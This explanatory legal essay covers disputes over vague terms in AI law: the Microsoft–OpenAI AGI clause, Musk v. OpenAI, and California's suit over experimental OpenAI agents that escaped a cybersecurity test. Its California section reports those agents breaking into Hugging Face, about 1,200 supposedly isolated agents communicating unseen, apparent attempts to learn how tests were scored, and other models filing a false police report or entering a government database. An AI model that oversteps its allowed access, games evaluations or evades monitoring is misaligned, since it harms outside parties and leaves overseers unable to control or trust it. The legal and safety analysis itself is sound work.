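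One term of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a number instead of the concept of AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration that it had arrived, its models were subject to limits on computing power. Engineers can check such limits by counting the operations used to train a model, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Only OpenAI could start the panel's review, so the experts could not have declared AGI if OpenAI chose not to raise the question. When the companies announced the panel, they did not name its members or publish the test it would apply. American courts generally uphold the decision of an expert whom both sides agreed to trust, unless there was fraud, bias or an obvious mistake, so the losing company would have had little chance of overturning the decision in court.

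The experts would also have had to choose how to run any test they used. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and works out their goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects models to the test and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A panel could reasonably have preferred either figure, and the choice might have decided the outcome.

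OpenAI and Microsoft stated in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they amended the deal two months later. Under the amendment, announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft published the same terms, and it keeps a license through 2032, which is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, both concluded that the AGI clause is gone. The companies have not said so directly and the contract is private, but none of the announced terms depend on AGI any longer.

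In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society noted that he gave no definition or test. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI on the basis of that opinion, and its payments to Microsoft would then have depended on the panel's decision. By September, the remark had no effect on what either company owed.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*: decided on the calendar

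In February 2024, Elon Musk sued in a San Francisco court, seeking a ruling that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. By the 2026 trial, the claims were that OpenAI and two of its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back.

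Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used a nine-member advisory jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

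The result did not give "safe" or "AGI" a legal meaning, despite the witnesses' testimony about them, because a missed deadline ends a claim regardless of its merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers warned that an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact, and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. A successful appeal would settle only the timing, and a ruling on what OpenAI had promised would require a further trial.

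### Four ways to settle the same word

Suppose a hospital buys software that summarizes patient records, under a contract that requires at least 99 percent of the summaries to be "accurate". The hospital checks 1,000 summaries and finds mistakes in 40, but only three have a mistake that could change a patient's treatment. That makes 96 percent of the summaries accurate by the first count and 99.7 percent by the second, so whether the vendor broke the contract depends on which mistakes count.

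| Method | How it deals with the 40 and the 3 | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A judge reads the word in context; experts testify about trade usage; doubt may count against the drafter | The parties, and lower courts if an appeal court publishes an opinion |
| Settlement | The parties can agree on money or disclosure without choosing a count | The parties |
| Drafting | The contract specifies which mistakes count, who checks and how many summaries | The parties, though others may copy the clause |
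| Appointed panel | Clinicians whom both sides accept read the summaries and decide | The parties |

Drafting is the cheapest method when the parties can foresee the disagreement, as they easily could here. They could specify in one sentence that only mistakes capable of changing treatment count. They might still dispute some of the 40 errors, and a panel of clinicians could settle that better than a jury because the question is medical and the panel would have the records. A panel is less useful when nobody agrees on the concept. Microsoft and OpenAI's experts would have had to interpret the term "AGI" as well as decide whether it had been achieved, and the companies abandoned the arrangement after six months.

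Private definitions can spread when many companies use the same form. UnitedHealth used the same sentence about physicians across its policies, so one appeals court ruling on the phrase "make decisions" could settle its meaning for thousands of members. If every hospital negotiated its own definition of "accurate", each would know what its own contract meant, but a ruling on one contract would be of little use in interpreting the others.

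## "Reasonable safeguards" for frontier models: California v. OpenAI

A hospital can define "accurate" in a contract. Most of the people California accuses OpenAI of endangering had no contract with the company, so the state is relying on two broad statutes and on words that neither statute defines.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation of experimental OpenAI models, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to enter another company's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed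 five customer datasets. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026.

### The statutes and the undefined words

California Attorney General Bonta cites two statutes in the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials stop a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a considerable number of people share.

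| Word | How it enters the case | Defined in either statute? |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate" | Bonta's description of the safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI lacked | No |
| "Reasonable" | The judge-made test for a public nuisance, which must be an unreasonable interference | No |
| "Foreseeable" | Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" | No |

Bonta has to persuade a judge that running the tests with those safeguards was unfair, or that it interfered unreasonably with the public's rights. He doesn't have to prove separately that the safeguards were "inadequate". California appeals courts have used at least three definitions of "unfair" in consumer cases. For nuisance, the state's supreme court held in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the judge should compare the gravity of the harm with the social value of the defendant's conduct, a comparison close to the risk-utility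 test.

Showing that harm was "foreseeable" may not be enough for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it while actually knowing of the hazard. If the judge takes the same approach, Bonta will have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, and he alleges that it acted "knowingly".

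The deception claim depends less on these words. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and a judge can check that assurance against the facts. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI may respond that the two figures count different things, since neither statute defines "loss of control".

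No court has ruled on what any of these words mean in this case. When one does, a judge will probably decide without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. Either side can then ask the judge for a written statement of reasons, which would be more informative than the verdicts against Tesla and Meta.

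Bonta wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000. Counting misleading statements can produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications individually.

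Other states have used nearly the same words. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's lack of "oversight and adequate safeguards". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that also alleges a lack of "adequate safeguards or oversight". Neither office explained what safeguards would have been adequate.

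### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

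OpenAI had acknowledged on August 26 that its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These changes suggest that better precautions were feasible, although California's rule on later improvements generally bars them as proof of fault. OpenAI could also argue that they make a court order unnecessary.

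Bonta's most pointed allegation is that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections in its public models when it experiments on them. OpenAI has a good technical answer to part of this. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test even if it has the skill, so evaluators have to weaken the refusals to find out what it can do. But a model without those refusals needs a more secure test environment, and OpenAI's failed.

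### The company's own framework and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given these cases a statutory standard by requiring developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure instead. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight.

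SB 53 lets each company decide what safeguards to include in its framework, but requires the company to follow them. A company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he did not list SB 53 among the statutes in the caption, which may be because of the law's precise definitions. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion caused far less harm than that, although OpenAI's tests might still have carried such a risk. Bonta could also use a breach of SB 53 to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

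Even without SB 53, a judge can treat a company's own rules as evidence of what care requires. The California Supreme Court allowed this for a police department's emergency driving instructions in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). But OpenAI's framework may be too open-ended to settle much. Under the version it published in April 2025, before deployment a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard no clearer than "adequate". A "Critical" model also needs them during development. The models in the July tests were still experimental, so what the framework required depended heavily on which level they had reached.

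Pennsylvania's announcement states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but California's complaint places the model in a research environment, where a rule about deployment might not apply.

Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without certain safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. A judge would interpret such a passage much like a contract, although no customer negotiated it and only the state can enforce it.

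Bonta can also rely on OpenAI's security commitments. The company made them in a binding agreement when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, and they include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report. The agreement's wording would determine whether the committee had to review an unreleased model in a test.

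All these documents give a company a reason to promise less. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict that companies' lawyers will push to tone down candid warnings, because honest companies create the most evidence that a harm was foreseeable. Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings, which he says go back nearly a decade, as this kind of evidence. VandeHei and Allen expect the defense to reply that companies that spoke often about the dangers also worked to reduce them. SB 53 requires the largest companies to make some disclosures, but these can be vague.

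### What other laboratories do

If every major laboratory has this problem, OpenAI can argue that its safeguards were normal for the industry. Since *T.J. Hooper*, courts have treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. Comparing OpenAI with other laboratories would help Bonta if he could show that a competitor had run similar tests without any agent getting out.

He may struggle to find one. Four days before he sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court under the same law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of loss-of-control events. Its examples include an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a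 false report and an OpenAI model that got into an Australian government health database.

Each new incident at another laboratory strengthens the nonprofits' case, because they argue that no company can reliably control its systems and that all five "must be stopped". On their theory, the only adequate safeguard might be not to run the test. Bonta, by contrast, argues that AI can achieve its potential if companies build it safely, and widespread failures make it harder for him to show that OpenAI was unusually careless.

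Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct. If both suits continue before different judges, the same court could define "unfair" in two ways for the same event.

### NIST, ISO and older security standards

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the two documents named in Colorado's 2024 act, would help either side only a little, because neither document specifies how to seal a test environment. *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024), an article by a law and computer science professor at Ohio State University, notes that NIST described its framework as neither "a checklist" nor "an ordered set of steps".

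Older computer-security standards are more concrete. NIST's catalog of controls for federal systems includes a rule that a network should block all traffic by default and allow only approved traffic. An expert could compare OpenAI's test environment with that rule. But the catalog is voluntary for private companies, and OpenAI might answer that some evaluations need to connect to outside services.

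Bonta's office has also defined a similar phrase before. In a 2016 report on data breaches, then attorney general Kamala Harris wrote that an organization lacked "reasonable security" if it failed to adopt every applicable item on a published list of 20 controls. The report had no legal force, but it shows that the state can tie "reasonable" to a specific document when a suitable one exists. The 2016 list mostly covered keeping intruders out. OpenAI had to contain its own agents, and no comparable list for that task is generally accepted.

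### METR's investigation and the White House accord

In August 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation that found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These findings are useful evidence about monitoring, because a judge can ask why nobody at OpenAI noticed, but they don't establish how much monitoring the company owed the public.

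METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, while Hugging Face believed they wanted the test answers. The difference probably matters little in law because foreseeability usually concerns the general kind of harm, so Bonta would not need to prove that OpenAI should have predicted the agents' exact aim.

Bonta may have trouble using METR's report directly. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the California Supreme Court barred experts from repeating as fact case-specific information they know only from other people's out-of-court statements, so he might have to call METR's investigators as witnesses. OpenAI's August report is easier to use, since a party's statements are generally admissible against it.

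The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 came too late to define reasonable conduct in July. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), OpenAI and five other companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A judge could borrow from those standards when writing an order about future tests. If OpenAI publicly promised to meet them and did not, the state could also allege deception.

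### Could an opinion based on model evaluations meet Rule 702?

Bonta's suit is in state court, so *Sargon* governs the expert testimony. Rule 702 would apply if, for example, Hugging Face sued for damages in federal court. In either court, evaluations could support several expert opinions, some much stronger than others.

An expert could most easily defend the opinion that a particular control would have kept the agents inside the test environment. Someone could test this by rebuilding the environment, switching the control on and running the same models many times. This satisfies *Daubert*'s testing factor, although OpenAI holds the models and logs needed for the test.

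An opinion about how often agents would escape in the future is harder to support. If no agent escapes in 500 trials with the control on, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or up to 600 escapes a year if the company ran 100,000 such tests annually. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A careful expert would limit the opinion to the conditions of the trials.

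An expert would have the most trouble defending the opinion that OpenAI's earlier evaluations should have led it to expect an attack. Choi observes that models often perform worse in the real world than in tests, and that most standard metrics rely on historical data that may not represent real conditions. He concludes that AI testing is "not yet a mature science". A judge could find too wide a gap between the test scores and the prediction, as the trial judge did in *Joiner*.

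Choi nevertheless thinks AI testing offers more objective evidence of care than ordinary software testing, where a program can fail at any point without warning. He was writing mainly about models that classify or predict, for which a tester can hold back some data and count the model's errors on it. Testers have no comparable set of correct answers for an agent that has been given a goal and a network connection.

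Under *Kumho Tire*'s standard of professional rigor, the plaintiff's expert has a better argument, because AI companies themselves rely partly on evaluations to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a judge that the method is unreliable. It could still object that a score does not show what "adequate" means. Deciding what is adequate requires a threshold, and none of the documents described above contains one for this kind of test.

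### Choi's proposal: choose the rule by what experts agree on

Choi would address the missing threshold by changing the legal rule. He first asks whether society depends on the work, then whether experts agree on how to do it.

Choi compares AI with early aviation. The American Law Institute classified flying as "ultrahazardous" in 1938 because pilots could not control aircraft reliably, crashes did serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Operators therefore had to pay for the damage they caused on the ground even if they had been careful. He thinks courts should treat AI the same way until its services become essential.

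After that, Choi would choose the standard of care based on whether experts agree. Where they disagree and developers have to use their judgment, he favors the malpractice standard that applies to doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, jurors may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the custom was sensible, and a respectable minority's practice can count as customary. Where experts agree on a baseline, ordinary reasonable care would apply. Choi expects expert agreement to develop faster for AI than for conventional software, because AI developers make fewer design decisions by hand and can measure errors more easily. He notes that they still choose many training settings by trial and error.

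The choice of rule would determine how much OpenAI gains from its point about other laboratories.

| Rule | When Choi would apply it | Effect of similar failures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | AI services are not yet essential | None |
| Malpractice | AI is essential, and experts disagree | Could win the case for OpenAI |
| Reasonable care | AI is essential, and experts agree on a baseline | Evidence for OpenAI, but not proof |

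Choi published the article in 2024, and the spread of ChatGPT has since weakened the case for calling AI uncommon. However, testing agents' hacking skills with their protections removed is still rare, and strict liability fits that activity better than it fits chatbots. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), a California appeals court applied strict liability to the test-firing of a rocket motor. Strict liability would spare Hugging Face from having to prove what safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could answer that access to five datasets is very different from the damage an explosion or a plane crash does.

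The malpractice stage also has a weakness, because relying on customary care would let a handful of competing companies decide how much danger strangers must accept. Patients choose their doctors and can ask about the risks, but Hugging Face never hired OpenAI. Choi recognizes the general problem and doubts that an occupation should govern itself when many of its leaders say publicly that self-governance can't work.

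### The worry about setting standards after the harm

Fathom, an organization that favors standards written and regularly updated by experts, objected in late 2025 that lawsuits set the standard of care only after someone has been hurt, and that the judges and juries who set it lack expertise. It argued that the field will have changed so much by the time of a trial that the result is unlikely to tell companies what to do next. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, argued that nobody agrees on what "reasonable protections" or "unreasonable risk" should mean, or on who should decide, and urged Congress to prevent 50 different state regimes.

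The *Bookout* and *Benavides* verdicts each came about six years after the crash. At that pace, a jury would judge the July 2026 tests around 2032, relying on experts' recollections of a field that had since changed. Hindsight could also distort the jury's judgment. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

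The objection is weaker against Bonta's suit, because a judge would probably decide it and could order changes before trial. Fathom's alternative also needs experts who agree, and the people who know most about containing agents work mainly for the companies involved. A standard written in advance can also miss the danger. OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had a published framework.

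If Bonta wins, the judge's order will have to be more specific than the statutes. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" data-security program because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. The decision does not bind a California judge, but California courts also refuse to enforce vague injunctions. An order requiring OpenAI to adopt "adequate safeguards" could fail for the same reason, so the judge would probably have to specify details such as who may connect a test environment to the internet and how quickly someone must respond to an alarm.

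## How consistently judges admit experts and use technical standards

There are too few AI cases to show how often judges agree about technical evidence, but lawyers and academics have studied much larger numbers of rulings, mostly in cases about machinery, medicines, forensic science and patents.

### What judges do with a published standard

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability". They checked the results by hand and kept 107 reported cases with relevant discussion of standards. They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a tort case on its own, and that departing from one rarely loses it. The effect of a standard depends largely on what a party uses it to prove, and they sorted the cases by seven such uses.

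| What the standard is meant to prove | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a duty | *Saunders* (2022), an electric utility | Industry code was only evidence; breaking a federal permit counted for more |
| The defendant was careless or the design defective | *Bhoodai* (2022), ISO standards | Admitted as "one of the factors" |
| A safer design was feasible | *Sappington* (2008), a later ANSI standard | Admitted |
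| The industry knew of a danger | *Fillingane* (2002), a 1975 standard | Did not prove what the industry knew in 1974 |
| The user was at fault | *Whyte* (2003), a hammer standard | Excluded, because jurors might think it bound the user |
| The seller's claims were false | *Herrera* (2023), claimed compliance with ASTM standards | Expert could say the seller never tested for it |
| How large punitive damages should be | *Cooley* (2011), possible workplace-safety penalties | Too speculative to help |

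A standard published after a product's release can show that a safer design was possible, even if it does not show that the industry already knew one was needed. This difference will matter in AI cases because many relevant standards will come out after the product that hurt someone.

Some disagreements over technical standards don't depend on the purpose for which the standards are offered as evidence. Federal workplace safety rules bind employers, not manufacturers, and a federal judge in Wisconsin called them irrelevant and misleading in a suit against a machine maker. Connecticut's high court had earlier allowed evidence about the same kind of rules in a product case, finding it relevant to what consumers expect.

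In Pennsylvania, whether jurors can hear that a product met technical standards has depended on which court heard the case. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to hear that a bicycle helmet met federal performance criteria, after predicting that Pennsylvania would adopt the Third Restatement. The state's supreme court declined to adopt the Restatement in 2014. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the state court held that a manufacturer can't use compliance with government or industry standards to defend a design under the risk-utility test. It reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the company's conduct.

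The survey relies on reported decisions, which are a small and unrepresentative share of lawsuits, and Hurwitz and Lu say their sample is too small for econometric analysis. They describe patterns without counting how many of the 107 cases fit each one. They also disclose that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the first draft of the survey and of the predictions about AI from their case summaries and an outline, and that Hurwitz then revised it. They asked the model whether it was making anything up. The survey still contains at least one mistake, though the model may not have made it. A footnote cites a Michigan decision, *Estate of Hicks v. Church Insurance*, but the name combines those of two separate cases, one from Pennsylvania and one from New York, and the database number belongs to the New York case.

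The main finding is still believable because it matches what courts have held about industry custom since *The T.J. Hooper*. But the individual case descriptions need checking before anyone relies on them.

### What the survey predicts for AI

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, well before any court treats one as defining a legal duty. They describe four kinds of standards: management frameworks such as NIST's and ISO's, testing methods, operating practices such as monitoring and age checks, and norms for marketing. They don't expect a company to owe strangers a duty merely because it announced that it follows best practices. Courts usually also ask whether someone relied on the promise or whether it increased the danger.

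They expect arguments over whom a standard addresses, since one written for the company that deploys a model may have little bearing on the company that built it. Experts will also borrow standards from cybersecurity or ordinary software when no standard fits the system in dispute. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), a federal judge let an expert use "equivalent" standards in this way and left the objections to the jury. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to the customs of AI developers as they do to those of doctors, because AI engineers are not a licensed, self-regulating profession. Their doubt is a problem for the malpractice stage of Choi's proposal.

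*Garcia* raises the questions of what standard could apply when the hazard is psychological, and what "industry practice" means when a few companies set it. Early settlements keep appeals courts from ruling, although companies may change their products anyway to avoid more suits.

Their Tesla example is a class action over the marketing of "Full Self-Driving", not *Benavides*. The parties disputed whether Tesla's claims implied a higher level on SAE's automation scale than its cars had, and whether the company had sought permission for Level 3 features in California. The scale gave both sides terms to describe what a buyer might reasonably have understood, and nobody needed it to define what a careful carmaker does. This seems the most realistic early use of AI standards, because the parties only have to agree on what words mean.

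### Whether judges understand the Daubert factors

Much of the variation could come from judges who don't understand the factors. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges, chosen at random in proportion to the number in each part of the country's judiciary. About 71 percent of the judges approached agreed to a telephone interview. The judges overwhelmingly supported screening experts, whichever test their state used. But only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates.

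The result is less alarming for engineering cases, because a judge who can't define falsifiability may still notice that an expert never tested a theory. Judge Selna noticed this about the theory of the Toyota bug. Not understanding error rates is a bigger problem, especially in AI cases that depend on test scores.

The survey is also 25 years old. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from CSAFE, a research center on forensic statistics, reported a newer national survey. Judges still tended to underestimate how often forensic methods go wrong, though much less than lawyers and the public did. Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence. Training may have caused this, or judges who were already skeptical may have sought out more training.

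### Whether the choice of rule changes anything

Earlier research reviewed in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) gives reason to doubt that the states' division between *Daubert* and *Frye* is a major source of inconsistent rulings. One study of 693 criminal appeals found that adopting *Daubert* had no statistically significant effect on how often courts admitted experts. Another, of 399 federal trial court opinions, found that general acceptance, the *Frye* test, still played a critical role in *Daubert* rulings.

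Published opinions are a biased sample, though, because lawyers respond to a stricter rule by no longer hiring experts who would fail it. The admission rate can therefore stay the same while the standard rises. Cheng and Yoon looked at defendants' behavior instead. A company sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, which applies the state's tort law but the federal rules on experts. If defendants think *Daubert* is stricter, those in a *Frye* state have an extra reason to move their cases. That reason disappears when the state adopts *Daubert*, so fewer cases should move.

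Suppose the share of eligible tort cases that defendants move to federal court falls from 20 to 16 percent in a state that adopts *Daubert*, and from 21 to 20 percent in a neighboring state that keeps *Frye*. The neighboring state's fall of one percentage point is an estimate of how much the share would have fallen without the new rule, so the estimated effect of adopting *Daubert* is a fall of three points.

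Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert* in 1997, with a similar part of New York, which kept *Frye*, and then extended the study nationwide. They found no practical difference between the two tests. They suggested that *Daubert* had made judges more alert to weak science, whatever their state's formal test.

Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, applied Cheng and Yoon's method to about four million cases from 1990 to 2000 and reached the opposite conclusion. More cases moved from state to federal court in *Frye* states after federal courts adopted *Daubert*, and fewer moved once a state adopted it too. They argued that Cheng and Yoon had miscalculated the removal rates and included cases that hid a small effect. After correcting the study population, they found a statistically significant fall in removals in Connecticut as well.

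Jurs and DeVito could examine the earlier study's mistakes, and their result fits a federal survey. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) compared federal judges' answers from 1991 and 1998, and the later group reported examining experts more closely and admitting fewer. But moving a case to federal court shows only what defendants' lawyers believed about the rule, so neither removal study shows whether two judges who apply the same rule would treat the same expert alike.

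### The counts behind the 2023 amendment

In *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Jackson and Trask (2021) examined how judges described their task in 1,059 federal opinions from 2020 that admitted or excluded an expert. In 65 percent, the judge never mentioned that the side offering the expert must show reliability by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. In 13 percent, the judge used language that favored admission, such as the "liberal thrust" of the federal rules. In 6 percent, the judge stated both the preponderance standard and a preference for admission, although the two conflict when the evidence is evenly balanced.

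In the federal court in Manhattan, judges applied the correct burden in 12 cases, left it out in 25 and cited the liberal thrust in 13. Two judges there described different standards in the same lawsuit.

Jackson and Trask did the study for Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporations and defense lawyers that wanted the rule amended. The results are weaker evidence than the group suggested, because an opinion that doesn't mention the burden may still apply it. One New Jersey judge cited the liberal thrust and then excluded the expert's testimony as "inadmissible wool gathering". The study's other main finding, that judges were split in 57 of the 93 federal districts, adds little. If every judge had the same 35 percent chance of mentioning the burden, a district with 11 opinions, about the average, would show a split more than 99 percent of the time.

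Old precedents help explain the errors. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Why Loudermill Speaks Louder Than the Rule* (2020) argued that judges kept citing decisions from before *Daubert*, such as the 1988 appeals court case *Loudermill*, without noticing that the rule had changed in 2000. Judges can repeat a sentence from an old opinion for decades because each one cites the previous decision.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee on evidence rules, describes how the amendment came about. The project began in 2016 with a complaint about forensic witnesses who claimed certainty that their methods couldn't support. The committee considered a separate rule for forensic experts, but nobody could agree on what "forensic" covered. It also considered a ban on overstatement, but members feared arguments over the wording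 of every opinion, and the Justice Department objected. The committee settled for a small change to the rule's last condition.

The committee also put the burden of proof into the rule's text. Previously, it had appeared only in a footnote to *Daubert* and a brief passage in the notes to the 2000 rule. Capra observed that *Daubert* has "language" for everyone, so lenient and strict judges could both quote it accurately. Defense groups wanted the notes to list the decisions that had misapplied the rule. The committee refused, partly because a judge who called a weakness in an expert's opinion a matter of "weight" might already have found the opinion reliable. Any count based on the wording of judges' decisions is unreliable for the same reason.

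### Rulings since the amendment

*How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025), written by law-firm authors, compares rulings in the four busiest patent courts from the year before the amendment and the year after it.

| | 2022 (55 decisions) | 2024 (31 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | 45% | 42% |
| Admitted some and excluded some | 33% | 56% |
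| Excluded the evidence | 22% | 3% |
| Stated the correct burden of proof | 16% | 23% |
| Seemed to put the burden on the challenger | 56% | 31% |
| Cited a presumption of admission | 35% | 13% |

Judges' language improved, but the share of rulings that admitted everything barely changed. The comparison is rough because the mix of courts also changed, with Delaware producing two thirds of the decisions in 2022 and less than half in 2024. All 14 of the 2024 decisions from the Eastern District of Texas still cited the 2000 version of the rule, which suggests that judges there were reusing old text.

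*Patent damages* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, used a larger sample of 1,314 rulings on damages experts between 2015 and 2024. Judges excluded at least part of the testimony in about 41 percent of the 2023 rulings and 46 percent of the 2024 rulings. With about 160 rulings a year, that difference could easily be due to chance.

CRA also compared the five judges who made a third of the rulings with the other 232 and found similar exclusion rates, which it took as a sign of general consistency. But group averages can hide differences between individual judges. If one judge excludes 20 percent of experts and another excludes 70 percent, their average is about the same as that of two judges who each exclude 45 percent.

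Appeals courts have changed more clearly. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, counted ten of the thirteen federal appeals courts as following the amendment, though they had some reservations about half of them. They are defense lawyers who welcomed the change, but they also reported exceptions. In January 2026, more than two years after the amendment, a federal judge in Missouri applied the old version of the rule.

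The largest exception they discuss is *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (2025). The federal appeals court in Richmond held, 2–1, that a trial judge had gone too far by excluding an expert over the facts behind the expert's opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026. The Chamber had hoped the case would settle a disagreement among the appeals courts.

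The appeals court in New York has also limited when judges may exclude experts. In the litigation over acetaminophen and autism, a trial judge had accused an expert of cherry-picking studies. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, the appeals court rejected that criticism because an expert may prefer one study to another for a coherent and scientifically plausible reason. A judge in New York who reads the research more skeptically than the expert may therefore have less room to exclude the opinion than a judge in Texas.

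Lawsuits over Sig Sauer pistols come closest to a controlled comparison of how judges rule on experts. People injured in accidental shootings blamed the pistols' design and offered comparable experts in several courts. Appeals courts in Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Denver upheld decisions to exclude opinions about what caused the shootings. A federal judge in Georgia admitted similar opinions, relying on cross-examination and careful jury instructions to expose their weaknesses, and the plaintiff won at trial.

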